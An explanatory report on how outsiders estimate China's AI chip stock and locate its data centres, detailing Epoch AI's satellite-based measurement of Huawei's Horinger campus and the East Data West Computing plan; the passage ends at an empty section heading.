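# Where China's Frontier AI Compute Is, and How Well Outsiders Can Know

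## Chips, data centres and how much of China's AI compute is on a public map

Chinese companies develop some of the world's most capable AI models. They train and run these models on specialised chips in data centres across China and, increasingly, in rented space abroad. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China. How well the controls work, and how far Chinese developers trail American ones, depends partly on how many chips China has, where they are and what they are used for.

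No public register lists China's AI chips or the data centres that house them. Chinese officials occasionally announce a national total, and outside researchers piece together the rest from satellite images, company filings, tenders and news reports. This work is called open-source analysis, though it is unrelated to open-source software. The researchers can estimate China's stock of AI chips to within a factor of two, if their error ranges are correct, but they can map only a small part of it.

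### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor designed to multiply large arrays of numbers, many at a time, which is most of what an AI model needs. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, especially its H100. The Chinese electronics company Huawei makes a rival line called Ascend. AI compute means the processing capacity of such chips, excluding any ordinary servers that may be in the same building.

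Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text or other data, while chips adjust the model's internal numbers step by step to improve its predictions. One such computation from start to finish is a training run, and frontier training means the runs that produce a developer's most capable models. The finished model then answers users, which engineers call inference. Each user's question can be processed separately, so a company can spread inference over many small sites.

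Training is harder to spread across sites. Each chip works on its own share of the data or the model, and after every short step the chips have to exchange results before they can continue. Slow links leave expensive hardware idle, so developers have usually put thousands of chips in one building or on one campus and joined them with very fast connections. A set of chips that can work on one training run in this way is called a cluster.

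The American controls of October 2022 limited the bandwidth of those links as well as the speed of arithmetic, according to Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the first of two articles with that title in the newsletter ChinaTalk (April 2026). Nvidia then made two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals but had weaker connections. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and reported using 2.788 million chip-hours in total. Corvino, in the second ChinaTalk article, uses that figure as his reference point for Chinese training. A cluster of 2,000 H800s would provide that many chip-hours in 58 days.

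### Counting in H100s and in megawatts

Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to be useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents a database of AI data centres by a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, is short:

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The operations are calculations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that most frontier training runs use, as far as Epoch AI can tell. The divisor is the rated speed of one H100. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed because the figure includes sparsity, a shortcut that most work cannot use.

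Zakaria counts a Huawei Ascend 910C as 0.77 of an H100 and an Ascend 910B as 0.34. Nvidia's H20, which the company cut down for the Chinese market after a second round of controls, counts as 0.15. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent by this measure to about 224,000 H100s.

The H100e unit has a known bias because it measures peak arithmetic and ignores memory. Zakaria thinks the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference, where memory speed matters more. The unit also relies on the manufacturer's unverified rating. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. A thousand H100e of Ascend chips is probably less useful to a developer than a thousand H100s.

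The other common unit is the megawatt of IT power, the electrical power available to the servers in a data centre, excluding cooling and other overheads. Someone who knows the number and type of chips can calculate it by multiplying the number by the power each chip draws together with its share of the server, then adding 14% for the remaining IT equipment. Outside analysts mostly have to work backwards, estimating power from visible cooling equipment and then the number of chips from power. For the last step, they need to know or guess which chip is inside. Three entries in Epoch AI's database for campuses in northern China, *Alibaba Zhangbei*, *Huawei Horinger* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, show how much the estimated number of chips depends on that guess.

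| Site | Chips (Epoch AI's estimate) | IT power | AI compute | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e | 190 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 560 |

Horinger has two and a half times as much compute as Zhangbei, with almost the same power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in the world by Epoch AI's count, has nearly 1,200 H100e per megawatt. If the chips at Zhangbei were Ascend 910Cs instead of H20s, the estimate for that campus would roughly triple, but the satellite images would look the same.

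### Five questions about a site

To judge what a data centre means for Chinese AI, an outsider has to find out five things, each from its own kind of evidence. The first is whether the site exists. A tender or press release may be enough to show this, although plans get cancelled. The second is where it is, which usually takes an address in a document or a patient search of satellite images. The third is how much AI compute it holds, which analysts estimate from its power and chip type. The fourth is who owns the chips and who, if anyone, rents them. Satellite images show neither, and analysts call the work of finding out attribution. The fifth is whether anyone uses the site for frontier training. This can't be inferred from the cooling fans, which turn the same way whether the chips are training a model or ranking short videos.

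The three Chinese entries are less certain about who uses the chips than about the buildings. For the Ulanqab campus, which the Chinese data-centre company VNET operates, Epoch AI dates the construction of individual buildings and gives a figure for compute. It names ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as owner and user of the chips, but marks both as "speculative". For Zhangbei, it lists the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba as the owner, without qualification, and as the "likely" user.

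Huawei owns the chips at Horinger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, think the campus probably serves a mixture of customers. Huawei's documents mention servers there whose main purpose is to train and run large models, and VNET describes its Ulanqab campus as a site for large language models that handles training work. These are the companies' general descriptions of their own sites, and they do not tie a particular model to either place.

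The same problem exists outside China. Epoch AI says it may analyse a data centre perfectly, wherever it is, and still not know who uses it, because the rental contracts are often secret.

### How much China has

National totals come from work that doesn't need a map. Zakaria counted supply by adding up the AI chips that Chinese companies obtain through every route, using sales data, company reports and, for the less transparent routes, simulations that draw thousands of random values from plausible ranges.

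| Route | Median estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

More than a third of the total is therefore outside China. Excluding the rented chips leaves about 1.8 million H100e that should be somewhere on the mainland. Among chips from Chinese makers, Huawei's two Ascend models account for about 700,000 H100e.

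Zakaria gives the total range as a 90% confidence interval, but calculates its ends by adding up the four low figures and the four high figures. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so if the errors are independent, a proper 90% interval would be narrower. On the other hand, the range for rented chips includes a multiplier for undiscovered access, which is partly a hunch. Zakaria claims to be right within an order of magnitude and would be surprised if the estimate were much more accurate than that. He also makes no deduction for chips that have burnt out.

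Corvino started from demand. He estimated how many H100e would have to run around the clock to serve China's chatbots, business customers, recommendation feeds, video generators and surveillance systems, and got 237,000. Chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so serving them needs about 431,000 H100e. For training, he took DeepSeek's disclosed hours, raised them by half because he suspects that Chinese laboratories underreport, and scaled up to all the laboratories he could think of. That came to 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that runs for four months of the year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.

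Inference and training together come to 558,000 H100e, which Corvino calls the floor. To estimate China's total, he assumed that only 20% of its chips are working at any moment and that the rest are in transit, in reserve, half installed or between jobs. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.8 million H100e. The total would be 5.6 million if 10% were working and 1.9 million if 30% were.

The agreement between the two estimates should count for little, even though the two men did not compare notes until they had finished. Corvino's evidence about workloads supports only the floor, and his last step multiplies that by five based on conversations and commonly quoted utilisation rates. His total also does not separate rented chips from the rest, because a chatbot's traffic looks the same whether a server in Hebei or in Malaysia handles it. So his figure matches Zakaria's only if the million rented H100e belong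 in it, and companies that pay rent for chips have good reason not to leave four out of five idle.

A third count measures ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the cumulative computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. That is a little over one million H100e, out of a world total of about 20 million. The count covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but excludes smuggled and rented ones. Zakaria's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, which is consistent with Epoch AI's count, although he took most of those figures from Epoch AI.

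Newer totals are higher. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million H100e, about a million of it rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated rented compute at about 1.2 million H100e, or roughly a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of about six million. Some of the rise since April must be new hardware, but some may come from a change in method, because ChinaTalk was using a new model by then.

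### Why the official figures do not help much

The Chinese government measures compute in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of calculations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports the official figure from the 2025 China Computing Power Conference, which was 788 EFLOPS by June 2025 in the 16-bit format FP16. That is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s at their 16-bit rating. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit rating, which is about twice as high, would wrongly give 400,000. Some other chips run no faster in 8 bits than in 16, so correctly converting the total to an 8-bit figure would require a list of the chips behind it.

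A later official figure is even harder to interpret. A reader commenting on Zakaria's article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which gives the country's AI compute as 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. The comment does not include the number format. If the figure is for 16-bit operations, it is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million for the mainland.

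But it would also mean that China doubled its AI compute in six months, adding the equivalent of 800,000 H100s. It is hard to see where the chips for such a jump would have come from. Legal sales of the H20 had stopped in April 2025. Zakaria's median estimate for smuggling in all of that year is 312,000, and his figure for everything Chinese makers have ever supplied is 904,000. Tao reports that the research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 EFLOPS for the same date. Changing the format from 16-bit to 8-bit would by itself turn 788 EFLOPS into 1,576. This doesn't prove that officials made the change, but it shows that the headline number can't be interpreted without knowing its format.

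It is also unclear what officials count as AI compute. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the business-intelligence firm Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, gives the national goal for 2025 as 105 EFLOPS. The reported figure for June of that year is seven and a half times as large. A gap that wide suggests that the two figures measure different things, even though Chinese construction has been fast. An official total may include older or smaller accelerators that Epoch AI's ownership count omits, and Zakaria leaves out the smallest Chinese makers because he could find no specifications for their chips.

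Private estimates also shift. Tao quotes an Epoch AI estimate that China has roughly 15% of world AI compute, three times its share in the 2026 ownership count. Epoch AI finds that China's share has fallen over time, but it is unlikely to have fallen that much in a few months.

### How much of it is on the map

Coverage is the share of an estimated total that a database places at known sites. Worldwide coverage has risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites at launch, with about 15% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and the estimate for 6 November is 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. By late November the list had 99 sites.

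The September edition of Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of Epoch AI's data, shows 86 sites, three of them Chinese. Globaia attributes the low number to the limits of what open sources can verify and warns against reading it as a sign of where companies are building.

An older Epoch AI database covers more than 500 systems, including smaller and earlier ones. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the public version gives full records only for clusters outside China and Hong Kong and anonymises the rest. Epoch AI therefore knows somewhat more about Chinese clusters than it publishes.

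The three named sites held just under 10% of the AI compute on the Chinese mainland in April 2026. Ulanqab had 123,000 H100e, Zhangbei had 32,000, and Horinger, with only one building in operation, had 19,000, for a total of 174,000. ChinaTalk's figure for that month is 2.8 million H100e, but only 1.8 million of those were on the mainland, and no map of China could show the rest. For the autumn, the share is between 6 and 7%. Horinger's figure rises to 81,000, which brings the three sites to 236,000, while the Institute for Progress's total is 4.6 million, including the million or so abroad.

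The mapped share is under a tenth, and it may have fallen during 2026 even though Horinger quadrupled. The site figures have errors, but Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the national totals are less certain than that. The list of sites may also be out of date. Globaia's count is from September, Epoch AI added 13 sites in the following two months, and its Horinger entry refers to construction times at another Huawei campus, in Wuhu. Each additional site as large as Horinger would add about two percentage points to the autumn figure. To match the coverage that Epoch AI claims for the world, its Chinese entries would have to hold about 1.6 million H100e, nearly seven times as much as these three hold.

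Some of China's compute is missing from Epoch AI's database by design, because the database mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and concentrates on large sites. Zakaria's figures imply that Chinese buyers had legally acquired about 217,000 H100e of Nvidia chips by October 2023, nearly as much as the three mapped sites hold today, and many of those chips probably went into buildings outside the database's scope. Epoch AI also concedes that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. For American sites, it relies heavily on the building and air-quality permits that counties put online, which include generator counts and sometimes blueprints. But its entries for the three Chinese sites rest mainly on satellite images, supplemented at Horinger by company disclosures and a local government notice.

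Chinese companies' compute is easier to find outside China. Epoch AI tracks sites in Malaysia and Indonesia whose tenants are probably Chinese. By ChinaTalk's count, these sites added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, three times the total compute at the mapped sites on the mainland.

How much the low coverage matters depends on which chips one is looking for. Corvino estimates the pool of training chips at 128,000 H100e, which is under 5% of his national total and about the size of the Ulanqab campus. He based the estimate on one disclosed training run and many guesses, and several competing companies would share the pool. Even if he is wrong by a factor of three, the chips that train China's best models are a small part of the national stock. They could be mostly at mapped sites or entirely at unmapped ones.

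## Huawei's Horinger campus: measuring a data centre from satellite images

Huawei's campus at Horinger is one of several in mainland China that Epoch AI has mapped by name, and a separate report explains how the researchers measured it. The campus is in the Horinger New Area, a development zone in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's estimates for August 2026 are 170 MW and 81,000 H100e. They rest on a series of inferences that begins with the cooling equipment on the roofs, and the last inferences are the weakest.

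### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI usually gets its first leads from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, but some of them name only a city or a county. Its researchers then look through satellite images of the area by eye. Images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free and frequent, and they show bare earth and new buildings, though they are too coarse to show equipment. When the researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it and compared them with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. If they can't find a site this way, they use AI tools to search for a document with a more exact address.

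A big flat-roofed building could also be a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI identifies a modern AI data centre by a combination of three features:

- cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, usually rectangular units with fans on top;
- backup generators, which are plain rectangular units in a row along the building;
- a substation, which in China often sits inside a building of its own, so that only the cables coming out of it give it away.

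According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's database, an analyst needs images with pixels of 50 cm or less to pick out the features that identify a data centre. The small fans on some cooling units are distinct only below 30 cm. A building of the right size surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. Architecture is a poor guide, since the Taipei Times (2026) describes Huawei's largest data centre, in Guizhou, as looking like a European town with a clock tower.

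Work at Horinger began after an official ceremony in October 2023, so finding the campus was easier than deciding which buildings mattered. Cottier and Bye found nearly identical three-storey buildings in all three of its zones, called West, South and North, but the rooftop cooling differs. In the North zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few smaller units, and its neighbour has no visible cooling at all, while the roofs in the South zone are crowded with equipment. Modern AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density, and so need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and excluded it, which left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West and two in the South.

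Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and are close together, usually within 10 km, even if they aren't networked. The figure of 81,000 H100e is therefore a total for the campus, and the largest cluster there that could work on one training run may be much smaller.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to get that heat out of the building. Cooling is therefore a useful clue to power, as Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The formula in Epoch AI's documentation is:

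IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

An analyst can count the cooling units in an image. To estimate the capacity of each one, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts capacity from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it occupies. Epoch AI divides the total cooling capacity by an overhead because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lights, which are not part of IT power.

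The model is most accurate for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the site gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

The model can also give a badly wrong estimate if someone misidentifies the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller error might go unnoticed at Horinger, where the roofs carry both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers.

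According to the model, the cooling at the four Horinger buildings could support a load of 286 MW if every rack were full. Epoch AI then multiplies its figures by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, which gives 216 MW for all four buildings and 170 MW for the three that are running.

The 76% figure may not hold for Huawei, because it describes the whole zone. Other companies have data centres there too, including an AI computing centre that China Daily reports belongs to China Mobile. Huawei's running buildings would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100e if all its racks were full, or 112 MW and 53,000 H100e if only half were, and satellite images can't show which estimate is closer.

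The cooling model is another source of error. Based on manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how hard the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not found errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the real cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as a power estimate from a known number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI tuned the model on these reference figures after finding larger errors, so they are a lenient test of it.

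Epoch AI gives a more cautious margin, expecting four in five of its power estimates to be accurate within a factor of 1.4. For Horinger's 170 MW, that gives a range of 121 to 238 MW.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish article on the Horinger study, reports that Epoch AI checked its cooling-based estimate against the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The estimate of 286 MW is 6% below the substation's capacity and 24% above that of the generators.

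This supports the estimate's order of magnitude but little more. Owners sometimes install far less backup capacity than the peak load, and a substation may have capacity for buildings that don't exist yet. If the two numbers cover the whole facility, including its cooling, an analyst has to divide them by Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.2 to 1.4 to get IT power. The substation would then support 217 to 253 MW of servers and the generators 164 to 192 MW, so 286 MW would look high.

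### Deciding when a building is running

A finished shell may stand empty for months. Epoch AI therefore adds a building to the total only when it sees signs of operation or has reason to expect them. The Horinger timeline up to August 2026 looks like this:

| Date | What the evidence showed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing begins in all three zones | 0 |
| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; Building 4 lacks several cooling towers | 0 |
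| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with some fans turning | 42 MW, 19,000 H100e |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1; a crane still over Building 4 | 42 MW, 19,000 H100e |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 complete, with fans turning and cars parked in front | 87 MW, 41,000 H100e |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 complete, with fans turning | 170 MW, 81,000 H100e |

A still satellite image can show that a fan is turning, because many satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments. A moving blade appears in a different place in each colour, which leaves a coloured fringe around the fan. Vapour is also a sign that the cooling system is running, because evaporative towers give off warm, damp air when they remove heat. Parked cars are weaker evidence, since they suggest only that staff are on site.

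None of these signs is enough on its own. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* (2026), the entry for a Meta data centre in Alabama, records coloured artefacts on a few fans when Epoch AI still put the site at zero megawatts. Construction equipment stood around a neighbouring building and the land was unfinished, so the researchers concluded that the images showed the final phase of construction.

The dates in the table are also approximate. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of Horinger, and a building may have started up at any time between two of them. Building 5, which accounts for nearly half of the compute, was almost complete on 12 May and running on 18 August. Epoch AI also assumes that each building is 76% full from the day it starts counting that building, but a few turning fans would look much the same if only the first rows of servers were on.

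Building 2 in the West zone had shown no sign of operation by the autumn. The local government announced that the building had gone through its "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI takes this to mean that the structure is complete and allows three more months to install the servers. It therefore expects the building to be running by late December, which would raise the campus to 216 MW and 104,000 H100e. The notice is useful evidence about the building, but the December estimate also depends on the three-month allowance, which is a rule of thumb.

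The entry for Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, depends more heavily on this kind of expectation. In an image from late December 2025, Epoch AI saw snow in the fan holes of some chillers on two of the six buildings. Warm air would have melted it, so those chillers were probably off while others were working. Epoch AI still counts the second group of three buildings as running from 3 January 2026, because it expected the work to be finished by then. Half of Zhangbei's 169 MW depends on that forecast, which Epoch AI has no later high-resolution image to check and nobody else has publicly checked from above.

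### From megawatts to chips

Once there is an estimate of power, the next formula converts it into a number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads account for the rest of each server and the other IT equipment in the hall. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI combines them into a single factor of 1.74, taken from the specifications of an Nvidia system. The factor for Huawei's servers could easily be different.

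The formula depends on the type of chip, which can't be determined from an image, so Epoch AI infers it from the owner and the date. For Horinger, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated that Building 1 holds a mixture of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, mostly 910Cs, and that the later buildings hold only 910Cs. The total for the three running buildings is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or one chip for every 1,500 watts. If each 910C counts as 0.76 H100e and each 910B as about a third of an H100e, this total matches the published 81,000 H100e to within rounding.

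The 90% interval for compute runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The low end is less than half the central estimate, so the interval is much wider than the factor of 1.4 for power.

Huawei's sales also provide a check on the result, since a site can't hold more chips than the company has made. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would have used about 11% of the supply available to it by August. That share is plausible for the company's flagship campus, but it doesn't prove that the chips are there.

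Building 6, the only new building under construction in August 2026, is expected to add much less compute per megawatt than the buildings already running. According to Epoch AI, it can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. After the deduction for empty racks, Epoch AI expects it to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e when it opens, probably in early 2028. That is about half an H100e per chip and 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with 480 per megawatt for the existing buildings. H100e doesn't account for memory, so the newer chip may be better for some work than these figures suggest. But scaling up Horinger's compute in proportion to its power would overestimate the addition by about three-quarters.

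Beyond that, outsiders can only guess what will be built on the campus. Construction of Building 3 had not started as of August, and one report mentions an unconfirmed second phase that could bring the total to 50 buildings.

### The same power with different chips

Zhangbei has almost the same power as Horinger but is estimated at only 32,000 H100e, because Epoch AI assumes Alibaba filled it with Nvidia H20s. At 0.15 H100e each, that is about 213,000 chips. Ascend 910Cs draw more power, so the same power could supply only a little over half as many, but each provides five times as many H100e as an H20.

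How much compute Zhangbei would then have depends on which campus supplies the conversion rate. Epoch AI assumes 910Cs at VNET's Ulanqab campus too, but gets about 17% more compute from each megawatt there than at Horinger. For an upper limit, Epoch AI puts Meta's Huntsville site at 167,000 H100e on 146 MW, on the assumption that it holds Nvidia's B300, a recent chip of the kind that US export controls aim to keep out of China. Applied to Zhangbei's 169 MW, the different rates give:

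| Chips assumed at Zhangbei | H100e per MW | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (Epoch AI's assumption) | 190 | 32,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910C, at Horinger's rate | 480 | 81,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910C, at Ulanqab's rate | 560 | 94,000 H100e |
| Nvidia B300, at Huntsville's rate | 1,140 | 193,000 H100e |

Replacing the H20s with 910Cs multiplies the estimate by 2.5 to 2.9, a bigger change than the worst case in the cooling equipment specifications and far bigger than the usual error in IT power. The B300 row, though not a realistic guess for Zhangbei, shows that the same building could hold six times as much compute as the published figure.

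Chip supply is only a rough guide to which row is right. Epoch AI's figures imply about 162,000 910Cs at Ulanqab and 105,000 at Horinger. If Zhangbei also held 910Cs, the three campuses would have over 40% of all those sold by March 2026. That would be surprising, given how many other buyers Huawei has, but it is possible. A mixture of chips is also possible.

The near-identical power of the two sites is partly coincidental. Horinger's 170 MW is the figure after a deduction for empty racks, but the Zhangbei entry lists no such deduction. Applying the same 76% factor to Zhangbei would reduce every figure in the last column by about a quarter. Epoch AI's capital cost of $6.4 billion for each campus adds no information either, because it is IT power multiplied by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever the chips are.

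In late 2024, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted that satellite images could reveal much about the number or type of chips in a data centre, or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can't show the chips but allow independent checks on construction and broad estimates of capacity. Judging by the evidence from Omaha and Horinger, Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power but right about the type of chip. The number of chips can't be known more reliably than their type.

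### What American permits add

In the United States, an analyst can check many of these guesses against permits that local governments put online. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators cause pollution. According to Epoch AI, such a permit gives the capacity of each generator, and the file often contains the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Any tax-reduction agreement may also be public.

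These documents can be very specific. Before the Walsh data centre was built, outsiders could learn from a filing with the California Energy Commission that it would have four storeys, 435,050 square feet of space, a load of 80 MW and 33 backup generators.

The closest equivalent for an unnamed data-centre project in the Horinger New Area is a trade listing from World Construction Network. According to the listing, the project includes computer rooms, diesel generator buildings and 110-kilovolt substations on 38 hectares, and is expected to be completed by the third quarter of 2027. The free summary omits the power capacity and the owner. An analyst can learn from such a listing that a data centre is planned and roughly when to buy a satellite image of it.

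American permits are valuable because they are independent of the images, although plans get out of date and the generators at the largest AI sites increasingly cover only part of the load. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on power, with figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and could choose the most trustworthy. Epoch AI also sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to see when a data centre is working, but it lists neither among its evidence for Horinger. The lack of permits matters most before construction begins, when there is nothing to photograph.

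### Larger rivals and missing buildings

Cottier and Bye say Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They searched the country's main hubs, examined several leading candidates in depth and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed it: VNET's Ulanqab campus and another Huawei campus at Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui.

Huawei officially launched its cloud data centre in Wuhu on 14 June 2024, according to a Sina report carried by Moomoo. TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country* describes the surrounding area as a 760-acre island of former rice fields in the Yangtze basin. Planners want the island to serve AI models quickly to Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing. Xataka reports a projection that Huawei's campus will have about 151,000 H100e by December 2027, slightly more than Epoch AI expects at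 Horinger in 2028.

Huawei shares the "data island" with three state telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. An analyst has to work out which company each building belongs to before counting fans, because an error would credit a whole building's compute to the wrong company. The island's stated purpose is inference, but that is the plan for the whole cluster, and we can't tell from it what Huawei runs in a particular hall.

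Cottier and Bye's ranking covers only the sites they found. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site for training its models and has switched on part of it. At full capacity, the site would have nearly six times Horinger's current power. The report relies on one unnamed person, and the gigawatt is planned capacity, so the chips now working may use less. If the report is right, though, Horinger will not stay near the top of the ranking for long.

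Sites below 100 MW are harder to find because, as Epoch AI notes, they attract less news and have smaller footprints. The Federation of American Scientists adds that smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings or city centres, without the features that make a large campus recognisable. Such sites could still hold substantial compute: at Horinger's ratio of computing capacity to power, a 100 MW site full of 910Cs would have about 48,000 H100e, 1.5 times Epoch AI's figure for Zhangbei. The 2,000 H800s that could have trained DeepSeek's V3 in two months amount to roughly 2,000 H100e, which would need only about 4 MW at the same ratio. Newer models may need far more compute than V3 did, but a cluster ten times as large would still use well under 100 MW.

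The cooling model also can't measure some large data centres. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one of them can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Some water-cooled chillers are indoors, where satellite images don't show them, and a few Chinese operators have put data centres underground. Epoch AI expects designs without visible cooling to become less practical as AI servers use more power in less space. For now, the rule that removed Horinger's North zone from the count could miss some AI chips. A hall with few fans probably doesn't house a dense AI cluster, but it could still hold some chips spread thinly among ordinary servers.

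## Ulanqab: what the national plan for western data centres reveals

The three mainland campuses that Epoch AI lists by name are close together. Ulanqab is about halfway between Hohhot, where Huawei has its Horinger campus, and Zhangjiakou, where Alibaba has its Zhangbei site. All three places are in regions that the Chinese government has earmarked for data centres under its East Data West Computing plan. If frontier training follows the plan, outsiders could use its map to look for the AI compute that nobody has publicly located. Ulanqab is a good place to test this, since Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) calls it China's largest base for AI computing.

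### Eight hubs and ten clusters

The plan moves data across the country, as earlier national projects moved water, electricity and gas. It first appeared in a March 2020 document from China's economic planning agency, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). The government launched it on 17 February 2022 with an order to build eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters. A hub is a whole region, and a cluster is a specific area within it where companies are supposed to build.

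| Hub | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

Despite the plan's name, three of the hubs are on the coast, and a fourth surrounds the inland megacities of Chengdu and Chongqing. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* lists several clusters fairly close to big cities, including Zhangjiakou near Beijing and Shaoguan north of Guangzhou. It includes Ulanqab and Horinger among the remote clusters.

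Cheap electricity is the main attraction of the remote hubs. A local official told China Daily that electricity makes up 60 to 70% of a data centre's operating costs at Horinger. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the Financial Times, gives the price in Ulanqab as about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with more than 0.60 in many large cities and about 0.80 in Beijing. At these prices, a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year, or 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, would save between 2 and 4 billion yuan a year in Ulanqab. Caixin Global puts the saving at 5 billion yuan, which would require electricity elsewhere to cost about 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

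Ulanqab also has a cool, dry climate, with an average temperature of 4.3°C at 1,500 metres above sea level. Outside air can cool the servers for nearly ten months of the year, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026). Land is plentiful, and Goldman Sachs estimates that building costs are about 20% lower than in China's larger cities. The government also wants data centres there because Inner Mongolia's wind and solar farms produce more power than the region can use. New data centres in the region have to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources.

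### Does training go west?

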